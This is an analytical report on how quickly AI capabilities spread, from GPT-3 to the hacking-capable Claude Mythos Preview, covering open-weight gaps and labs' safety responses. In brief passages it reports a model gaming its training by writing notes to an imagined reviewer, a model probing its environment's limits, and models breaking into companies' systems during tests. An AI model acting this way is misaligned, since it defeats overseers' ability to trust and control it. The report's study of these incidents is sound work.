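Cloutier and colleagues measured how close the open models came. They combined several benchmarks into one score for each period, with the best result on each benchmark set to 100. In 2023 Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA, scored 35.8 points below OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. R1 scored only 12.1 points below o1. Anyone who expected the earlier gap to recur would have been surprised by R1, though one gap is not enough to establish a trend. There was also a warning the month before R1, in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3. It scored 94.1 against 95.5 for GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models without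 o1's reasoning training.

Share prices fell sharply after R1's release, so investors had evidently not expected it. But Cloutier and colleagues judge that hardly anyone did economically valuable work with the model, and that professional use came later, with other open models. By their account, the surprise was how quickly a rival could reproduce a capability and release it openly.

Response times in these cases should be measured from the release of o1 if the institution was supposed to respond to AI reasoning in general, and from the release of R1 if it was supposed to respond to reasoning that no developer could withdraw.

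### Agentic coding

Agentic coding has no single launch date. In October 2023, researchers published SWE-bench, a test in which AI systems fix real faults in public software projects. The best model they tried solved about 2% of the problems. In March 2024, a demonstration of Devin, a coding agent from the company Cognition, went viral. Anthropic made its coding agent, Claude Code, generally available in May 2025.

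Many programmers date the real change to November 2025. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, Willison (2026) wrote that coding agents then went "from often-work to mostly-work", so people could use them daily without spending most of their time fixing mistakes, though he added that this took a while to become clear. In a post on 4 January 2026, he had already written that the models had crossed an "invisible capability line" (Willison, 2026), which makes the post an early dated acknowledgement by a specialist.

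The evidence for the November date is weaker than it looks. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, gives the same month, but he quotes Willison's January post, so his account isn't fully independent. Both date the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to November, but OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December, and Willison's later list of November's leading models has GPT-5.1 instead. Fowler does add evidence from his own experience. After almost four decades of programming, he wrote his last code by hand sometime in late 2025, and he didn't notice at the time that he had stopped.

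Forecasts made a year earlier give a more mixed picture. At the end of 2024, 421 people answered a survey about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they were unusually confident about AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared their median answers with the results:

| Measure | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
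|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

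The forecasters expected more progress on software faults than occurred. The scores showed no sudden change in November, although programmers noticed one. Both can be true because a slightly more reliable agent may score only a few points higher on a benchmark, but it can save a programmer from checking every step, and at some point delegating the work becomes worthwhile.

Revenue, a measure of adoption, was almost twice the forecast. Part of the error arose because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure instead of the correct one, which was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, which was still too low. Like the participants in OpenAI's betting pool, these forecasters were worse at predicting how much people would use AI than at predicting most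 of what it could do.

Progress in early 2026 also outpaced forecasts. The evaluation group METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes about half the time. Claude Opus 4.5's was 4 hours 49 minutes. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, somewhat above the long-run trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), on Planned Obsolescence, the blog where she publishes, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, half the year-end forecast with ten months to go. Cotra then raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

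The February measurement is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. The results on individual tasks are more certain. Of 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. In August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reported that milestones across games, mathematics and other areas were arriving 30% to 50% faster than Cotra had forecast in January.

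Other forecasters also brought their dates forward. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes this partly to new models and partly to a new version of METR's measure, so only some of the change reflects surprise.

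Progress in agentic coding seems to have been surprising in late 2025 and early 2026, but only modestly so for people who followed the benchmarks.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and shared it only with selected organisations. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in every major operating system and web browser without human help. It could also combine several flaws into one attack.

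There had been earlier public signs. Britain's AI Security Institute has tracked AI hacking ability since 2023, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes a marked jump with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Results on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, were another sign, because they exceeded forecasts for 2025 by 20 percentage points, the forecasters' largest underestimate on any benchmark. Some forecasters had wrongly expected labs to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny.

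Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) measured the jump by combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and comparing Mythos with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). An institution that had planned by the trend would have expected a model as capable as Mythos around November 2026, so it lost about seven months of preparation.

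The benchmarks mostly test exploit development (turning a known flaw into a working attack). Epoch AI found much weaker evidence of a leap in *finding* flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending. In curl, which has been heavily checked, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer of curl saw no sign that Mythos did better than earlier tools.

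Some early comparisons understated the jump because testers used an earlier version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger.

In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi disputes that Mythos broke the trend once its larger size and the time since earlier models are taken into account, though he considers the renewed ability to build larger models a break in itself. Epoch AI's comparison is more useful for measuring response, because institutions plan by the calendar and have less time to prepare when a model arrives early, whatever the reason. However, researchers drew that trend line afterwards, from little more than a year of data, and nobody had registered it as a forecast. Mythos was clearly a surprise in its ability to exploit flaws, and possibly also in its ability to find them.

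Anthropic must have known earlier than anyone else, but it is unclear exactly when. Cloutier and colleagues say they are assuming that training ended in mid-February.

### Candidate starting dates

The safest default is to measure each lag from the system's public release or announcement, because any institution could have known of the system by then. Measuring from the earliest signal is a better test of institutions that employ specialists to watch the field. The choice matters most for LLaMA, where starting from the leak instead of the GPT-3 paper shortens every lag by about 33 months. For agentic coding, starting from November 2025 instead of SWE-bench shortens every lag by about 25 months.

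| Case | Earliest signal | Who could see it | Public release or announcement | Other possible start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020, paper | Mainly specialists | 11 June 2020, access on request | 18 November 2021, end of waitlist |
| ChatGPT | By 18 November 2021, Instruct models | Developers | 30 November 2022 | Early 2022, end of GPT-3.5 training (OpenAI only) |
| Stable Diffusion | April 2022, DALL·E 2 | Public, with limited access | 22 August 2022 | None |
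| LLaMA | 28 May 2020, GPT-3 paper | Mainly specialists | About 3 March 2023, leak | 24 February 2023, Meta's announcement |
| DeepSeek R1 | 12 September 2024, o1 preview | Public | 20 January 2025 | December 2024, DeepSeek V3 |
| Agentic coding | October 2023, SWE-bench | Mainly specialists | May 2025, Claude Code generally available | March 2024, Devin; November 2025, more reliable agents |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 2026, Opus 4.6 | Public | 7 April 2026 | Mid-February 2026, assumed end of training (Anthropic only) |

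## How much time passed between the first signals and wide use?

Language abilities like GPT-3's went from a research paper to a chatbot anyone could use in about 30 months. The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview went from a restricted release to models anyone could download in four to seven months.

Lead times like these have up to three stages. In the first, a lab has detected the capability but has not released the model. The second runs from release to mass use. The third runs from the release of the best closed model, meaning one that people can use only through its developer, to an open-weight model of equal ability. The second and third stages start together, and deployment is wide as soon as either of them ends:

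lead time = detection to release + the shorter of (release to mass use) and (release to open-weight equal)

Outside institutions usually see none of the first stage, so their lead time starts with the release or an earlier research paper.

### From detection to release

Labs rarely publish the date they first noticed a capability. The closest substitutes are the end of training, a first announcement or the start of limited access. The training dates for GPT-4 and Mythos Preview in the table below come from Cloutier and colleagues. Epoch AI's May 2026 list of models gives separate publication and release dates for o3, OpenAI's successor to o1. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Google gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon before the public did get access. The Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while security partners evaluated the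 model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

| Model | Earlier event | Release | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of training, about 8 August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 218 |
| o3 | Announcement, 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 117 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Assumed end of training, mid-February 2026 | 7 April 2026, selected organisations only | About 50 |
| GLM-5.3 | Start of partners' evaluation | Publication of weights | About 14 |
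| Gemini 4 Argon | Partner access, 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 | 13 |

These figures can't establish a trend because the rows start from different events. Only the GPT-4 and Mythos Preview rows start close to detection, and even the end of training may come before or after it. Staff may notice an ability weeks earlier while testing unfinished versions of a model, or only after people have used the model for a while. The o3 row also differs because OpenAI announced the model almost four months before the public could use it, which gave outsiders that time to prepare.

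### From release to mass use

ChatGPT's 100 million users in two months is the best-known adoption figure in AI, but it says little about how many people kept using the service or how much. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, which has data up to mid-2025, gives a longer series based on press reports:

| Date | Total users | Paying users | Share paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 110 million | 6 million | 5.5% |
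| December 2024 | 350 million | 16 million | 4.6% |
| April 2025 | 500 million | 20 million | 4.0% |

The figure in the first row is barely above the one for early 2023. The early figure probably counted monthly users and the later series weekly users, though it is also possible that ChatGPT's use stagnated for a year. A threshold for wide use should therefore specify a period, such as a week or a month, as well as a number of users.

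Epoch AI also estimated use within the United States by multiplying ChatGPT's reported users by the American share of visits to its website. For March 2025, 160 million daily users times 15.7%, divided by a population of 340 million, gives 7.4% of Americans using it daily. Weekly use reached 10% of the population a little under two years after launch and 30% about six months later.

Electricity took around four decades to reach 70% of American households, and the telephone took about six. Later technologies spread faster, and if that trend had continued, a product launched in 2022 would have needed about 8 years to reach 10% and 10.5 years to reach 30%. ChatGPT was roughly four times as fast. The comparison somewhat favors ChatGPT, because the older figures count households that had bought a device or a connection, while anyone with a browser could try ChatGPT for free. Even counting from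 the GPT-3 paper, which adds two and a half years, ChatGPT reached 10% in about half the predicted time.

Evidence on firms is thinner. Ramp, a company that issues corporate payment cards, can see which of its customers pay for AI products. Epoch AI reweighted Ramp's figures by sector to match the mix of American businesses, and estimated that nearly 40% of businesses were paying for AI in mid-2025. An S-shaped curve fitted to the data reaches about 80% by 2028. Ramp's customers may adopt AI earlier than other businesses in the same sector, which the reweighting can't correct, so the true share was probably lower.

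Coding agents are harder still to count. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of software developers, about 31% of respondents said they used AI agents at work, and 14% used them daily. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that Claude Code had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue in November, six months after its general release. Revenue is a poor guide to the number of users, since a few firms may account for much of the spending, but a product with that income was in wide commercial use by any ordinary standard. The survey predates the improvement in reliability that Willison and Fowler noticed in November 2025, so its figures are probably much lower than those a survey would have found a year later.

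People who already use AI adopt new capabilities much faster. Epoch AI found that nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models through the router service OpenRouter moved to the latest model within two months. These customers only had to change which model their software called. Once a product is widespread, an improved model can reach mass use in weeks, so ChatGPT's growth from nothing is no longer the right comparison.

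### Is diffusion slow?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute that AI is spreading unusually fast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate the invention of a method from product development, adoption and the slow reorganisation of work around the new products. They argue that the later steps depend on how quickly people and organisations change, and that better models do little to speed this up. Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. Owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had redesigned the building and the flow of work, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety requirements to slow adoption further in fields where errors are dangerous, such as medicine.

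"AI as Normal Technology" questions whether adoption figures show that generative AI spread quickly. A survey found that 40% of American adults used it in August 2024, but many used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Comparisons of its adoption with that of the personal computer ignore both the hours of use and the high price of a computer.

In April 2025 about 95% of ChatGPT's users weren't paying, and the paying share had been falling. Most users therefore had little or no access to the best models. Pew Research Center surveys found almost no change between 2022 and 2024 in how often Americans said they interacted with language models. But Gallup found that the share using AI at least a few times a week rose from 11% in 2023 to 19% in June 2025. Sam Altman said in October 2024 that the volume of text OpenAI's systems handled had grown fiftyfold in about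 a year, while ChatGPT's users had grown about threefold. Epoch AI infers that the volume per user may have risen up to twentyfold, though it isn't clear what Altman was counting, and longer answers could explain part of the rise.

Epoch AI is probably right that people have taken up AI faster than almost any earlier technology, and Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that most organisations have changed little so far. The two claims are compatible because one concerns the number of users and the other how much work depends on the technology. The right measure for dating wide use depends on the harm in question. Large effects on employment require many firms to reorganise, so a regulator concerned with jobs may have years to respond. But criminals can use AI to break into a hospital's network even if the hospital hasn't reorganised. Slow adoption by organisations therefore gives little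 protection against hacking and may make it worse, because the organisations that need to adopt AI for defence are among the slow ones.

### How researchers measure the open-weight gap

For capabilities that a few people can misuse, the third stage matters most. Researchers estimate its length by looking at how long ago the best closed model was no better than today's best open one.

In a May 2026 study, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best model of any kind. Epoch AI's studies use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag for each day is the time elapsed since that date.

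The four-month gap depends on how Epoch AI defined "not significantly better." It resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores each time. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the gap grew to six months.

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on its release on 18 November 2025. Under the stricter rule, Kimi was therefore at least 153 days behind on its first day. If no better open model appeared, the gap would grow by a day each day, to 191 days by 28 May. This is why a gap averaged over a period will usually be longer than one measured on release days.

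The earlier study, from October 2025, covered the time since January 2023 and found a gap of about three months (3.5, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3). Epoch AI calculated that gap differently, by drawing one line for the best closed models and another for the best open ones and averaging the horizontal distance between them over the range of scores. The increase from three months to four could come from the change of method or chance, so it is weak evidence that open models were falling further behind.

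The gap also varied widely around the average. An open model, DeepSeek-V2, took about 14 months to match GPT-4 (a score of 125 against 126 counted as a match). But in July 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was statistically level with the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the gap briefly disappeared. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and put the same Llama model 71 days behind. GPT-4o had been released exactly 71 days before Llama, so the two results differ mainly in whether Llama had caught up with Claude or only with GPT-4o.

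Raschka measured the gap on the day each model's weights became public. It was 130 days for DeepSeek R1, 95 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. The shortest recent gap was 64 days, for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026. On 3 December it was still the best open model, and its gap had grown to 93 days.

### Why the published gaps are probably too short

Unreleased models shorten the measured gap in two ways. First, the gap is measured from a model's release, though the lab has had the model for some time by then. If Anthropic had Claude Fable 5.1, the model that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched, for 50 days before releasing it (roughly the interval assumed for Mythos Preview), Kimi's gap would be 114 days instead of 64. Second, labs keep some of their strongest models from the public, or release them so narrowly that there are too few public test results to score them.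 The measured frontier is then lower than the real one, and an open model appears to have caught up when it has matched only the best widely available model. Open models need no such correction, because their abilities leave the developer's control only when the weights are published.

For a regulator that learns of a model only at its release, the uncorrected figure may still be the more useful one.

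Public benchmarks introduce another error. Anyone can read their questions, so developers can tune models to them, deliberately or by failing to remove the questions from the training data. An analysis posted online in 2026 compared nine public benchmarks with eight whose questions were mostly private. For each benchmark, it measured the time from when a closed model first reached a score to when an open model did, and repeated this for a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

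The difference is large enough to take seriously, but tuning may not account for all of it. Testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese open models through other companies' servers, which may make the models perform slightly worse. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a private benchmark, which could have let closed models reach some scores earlier. Both problems would make the gap on private benchmarks look larger than it is. The true lag in general ability is probably longer than Epoch AI's figure of four months and may be shorter than ten.

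All these studies can measure only the gaps that open models have already closed. Scores that no open model has yet reached are censored observations. If open models are slowing down relative to closed ones, today's best closed model will stay ahead for longer than the published gap implies.

### The gap in hacking ability

Hacking has the most estimates of any single capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports tests of two open models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the main simulated attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. In AISI's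 tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the models had trailed the frontier by six to ten months.

Other estimates are similar. A Lyptus Research study of 291 tasks, reported by The Decoder, put the gap at about 5.7 months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

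In October 2026, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). On its hacking index, GLM-5.3 scored 160, above GPT-5.4 from March (157) but below GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165), both from April. Much of the difference from AISI's shorter estimate comes from the choice of end date. Mythos Preview had passed GLM-5.3's score by 7 April, a little over six months before Epoch AI published its result. But Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August and probably published the weights by the end of that month, which would make the gap under five months.

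| Estimate | Published | What it covers | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 (6 under the stricter rule) |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | General ability | 4–6 public, 8–10 private |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, on release day | About 2–6 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 |
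| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |

Price affects how quickly an open model's abilities spread after release. AISI estimated that one full attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model was the weakest of these. The hardware needed to run open models is getting cheaper too. A 2025 study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best AI within a year.

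### Why followers catch up and leaders stay ahead

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue that large investors tend to find new capabilities first, and that others gain them later without catching up with the leaders. Better chips and training methods give developers more performance per dollar. As a result, more developers can afford a given level of performance (the *access effect*), and every developer, including the richest, can reach a higher level on the same budget (the *performance effect*).

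An invented example makes the sizes clearer. Suppose a lab spends $90 million training a model, and efficiency triples every year. A year later the same performance costs $30 million, and after two years it costs $10 million, so a developer with that budget can now match the original model. If the first lab still spends $90 million, it now gets nine times as much effective computing power as it did at the start. In general, if the leader's budget is R times the follower's and efficiency grows by a factor g each year, the follower is

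ln R / ln g

years behind. With R = 9 and g = 3 that is two years, and it stays two years as long as neither number changes. A bigger budget for the leader lengthens the gap, and faster progress in efficiency shortens it.

The hacking scores fit this pattern. By October 2026, an open model had almost matched Mythos Preview's score, but the best closed models had risen to 171.

However, the observed gaps are much shorter than this formula suggests. According to Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5 was trained with about an eleventh of the computing power used for GPT-5, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. If efficiency triples each year, an elevenfold difference should take more than two years to make up, but Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 in under six months. Efficiency may be improving faster than threefold a year, or followers may be borrowing from leaders by copying published methods,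 hiring their staff or training on their models' outputs. If followers are borrowing, their speed depends partly on what leaders reveal, and budgets alone are a poor basis for predicting the gap.

### How long did Mythos Preview's abilities take to spread?

There are at least four candidates for the end of the lead time that began with Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026.

The earliest possible date for wide use is 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. CFR, an American think tank, had relayed a report that OpenAI was about six months behind. Epoch AI reports that, according to sceptics, GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, which would cut the lead to 16 days. But some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos. OpenAI could also still monitor and block GPT-5.5's users, so the release is better evidence of how soon a rival lab caught up than of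 wide deployment.

The second date is 9 June, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the general public (Nolan, 2026, in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). That was 63 days after the announcement. Three days after the launch, a US export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw the model, and it returned on 1 July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The return came 85 days after the announcement. Both figures measure how soon the public got the model's abilities other than hacking, because Anthropic's safeguards passed questions about cybersecurity to a weaker model, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains.

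The third is the publication of GLM-5.3's weights, probably in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (29 September 2026) that models with abilities like Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and GLM-5.3 scores five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. Still, in a separate test, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. For practical purposes, the ability was no longer under its developers' control, even if GLM-5.3 did not exactly match Mythos Preview.

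An open-weight equal to Mythos Preview certainly existed by 4 November, 211 days after the announcement, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview. Kimi took 148 days to match Mythos 5, close to the five months or so that GLM-5.3 had needed.

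### Lead times case by case

| Case | First signal | Wide deployment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020, paper | 30 November 2022, ChatGPT open to anyone | 30 months |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022, launch | About end of January 2023, 100 million users | 2 months |
| Stable Diffusion | April 2022, DALL·E 2 | 22 August 2022, weights public | About 4 months |
| LLaMA | 28 May 2020, GPT-3 paper | About 3 March 2023, leak | 33 months |
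| DeepSeek R1 | 12 September 2024, o1 preview | 20 January 2025, weights public | 130 days |
| Agentic coding | October 2023, SWE-bench | November 2025, $1 billion annualised revenue for Claude Code | About 25 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (hacking) | 7 April 2026, announcement | August to November 2026, open-weight equals | 4 to 7 months |

Several of these lead times could reasonably be different, depending on which events mark the start and end. GPT-3's falls from 30 months to 18 if wide deployment began when OpenAI ended its waitlist, and rises to 32 if it began when ChatGPT reached 100 million users. ChatGPT's rises from two months to 14 if its first signal was the Instruct models that developers could use in November 2021. GPT-3's 30 months also include improvements to the model, since the one behind ChatGPT was considerably better than the one in the paper.

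The long lead times in the table all start from a research result and most of the short ones from a working system, so the apparent drop from years to months may partly reflect different starting points. In the later cases, wide use followed within about seven months of outsiders seeing a working system. Agentic coding took six months from Claude Code's general release, and LLaMA leaked one week after Meta announced it. GPT-3 is the earlier exception, because it was a working product in June 2020 but took more than two years to reach the public as a chatbot.

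## How quickly did the AI labs themselves respond?

AI labs responded to each other's products within two to six months but took longer over safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first frameworks for dangerous capabilities between 10 and 18 months after ChatGPT's launch. In 2026, Anthropic took between three and eight months to discover that its models had broken into real companies' systems during tests.

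### Answering a rival's product

On 21 December 2022, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over the threat ChatGPT posed to its search business. ChatGPT had launched 21 days earlier, so Google took at most that long to recognize the threat. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to users in the US and UK in March.

| Jump | Rival's response | Date | Days after the jump |
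|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Google announces Bard | 6 February 2023 | 68 |
| | Anthropic releases Claude | 14 March 2023 | 104 |
| | Google opens Bard to the public | 21 March 2023 | 111 |
| o1 preview, 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek previews R1-Lite | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| | Google releases Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| | DeepSeek publishes R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
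| | Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 |

The responses to ChatGPT show how quickly labs can decide to release a model they have already built. Google had demonstrated LaMDA, the language model behind the first version of Bard, in May 2021. Anthropic trained an early Claude in spring 2022 and, by its own account, chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. ChatGPT's success changed both companies' minds about offering a chatbot. GPT-5.5 also came out far too soon after Mythos Preview for OpenAI to have trained it in response.

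Google rushed to release Bard, and the chatbot's first advertisement contained a factual error about a space telescope. Google's parent company then lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

### Why a lab's clock starts earlier

A lab can watch an ability develop while a model is still in training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two early responses to Mythos Preview. In February 2026, staff noticed that the model was gaming its training, for example by writing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The staff discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. In early April, the company began a wide effort to strengthen its defences, partly because a model as capable as Mythos was a target for well-resourced attackers. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work.

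Anthropic published this account on 31 August, about six months after it discarded the training. Outsiders usually have to wait for such accounts, and labs choose which events to include and how precisely to date them. Outsiders also can't see some responses when they happen. For example, IT Brief New Zealand describes how OpenAI stopped its own staff from using a new model that kept probing the limits of its environment, then restored access after rebuilding parts of its monitoring.

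### Restricting access before the frameworks

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was an early safety response to a language model. On 14 February 2019 the company announced the model but published only its smallest version, because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

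OpenAI announced the restriction together with the model, so its response lag, counted from the announcement, was zero. The restriction delayed public access for less time than OpenAI intended, because two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full-size model in August, about six months after the announcement. In November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, so the company may have overestimated the danger.

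OpenAI never published GPT-3's weights, and its long waitlist let it choose who used the model. Restricting access let the company cut off people who misused the model, but also let it charge for use. The restriction is therefore weaker evidence of a safety response than the GPT-2 delay, which earned OpenAI nothing directly.

### The first safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a company's written policy for dangerous capabilities. It lists abilities such as helping to make biological weapons, describes how the company will test for them, and sets out the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a given threshold.

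| Framework | Published | Days after GPT-3 paper | Days after ChatGPT | Days after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | 1,209 | 293 | 189 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023 | 1,299 | 383 | 279 |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | 1,450 | 534 | 430 |

The starting date changes the figures by a factor of up to six, but the order of the labs stays the same. GPT-3 is a poor starting point for Anthropic, which didn't exist until 2021. OpenAI's lag should arguably be counted from before GPT-4's release, because the company had the finished model from about 8 August 2022. That would make its lag 497 days instead of 279.

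Google announced Bard, its competitor to ChatGPT, 68 days after ChatGPT's release. It published a safety framework after 534 days, nearly eight times as long. The comparison is a little unfair, because Google already had the model behind Bard, while nobody had written such a framework before 2023. Still, Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that other labs could use as a template, and Google DeepMind took eight more months to publish its own.

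It is also unclear how much the new models prompted the frameworks. The British government asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before Google and 15 other companies promised at a summit in Seoul to have one. The summits may therefore explain the timing as much as the labs' own alarm does.

### When did a framework change a release?

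A published framework acknowledges a risk, but it becomes a substantive response only when it changes what a lab does. OpenAI called the first version of its framework a beta, and Google DeepMind expected to fully implement its own only by early 2025. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that the labs' policies firmly commit them to withholding a model that lacks the required safeguards. But the triggers are internal, and the policies don't explain how a warning would lead to a decision. Mengesha also notes that Anthropic's policy allows it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passes a threshold without them, so competition can weaken even a written safety response.

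Anthropic's policy clearly affected the release of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, 20 months after the company published the policy and 26 months after the release of GPT-4. Anthropic launched the model with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. There is no public sign that the policy changed the release date.

OpenAI's framework had a visible effect in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking. The company then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, even internally. On 26 August, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was delaying Astra's release while it re-evaluated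 its safety practices. The framework probably contributed to the delay, but it's impossible to say how much because the company was also dealing with a serious security incident. OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it warned that the model was too dangerous to release, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a summary of New York Times reporting. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access through a programme called Project Glasswing, whose members included Apple, Google and Microsoft.

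Anthropic restricted the model at the same time as it announced it, as OpenAI had with GPT-2. That was about 50 days after the assumed end of training in mid-February, though Anthropic would have spent part of that time on testing even if it had not restricted the model. GPT-2's staged release gave the public a weaker model and only OpenAI's partners the full one. Glasswing gave the full model to people who could reduce the harm, so the delay in wider release was useful even though other labs were bound to catch up.

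Anthropic's policy probably didn't require this decision. The October 2024 version set formal thresholds for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research, but listed hacking only as a capability to keep investigating. If later versions did the same, management made the most important release decision of 2026 at its own discretion, and another company with the same policy could have released the model.

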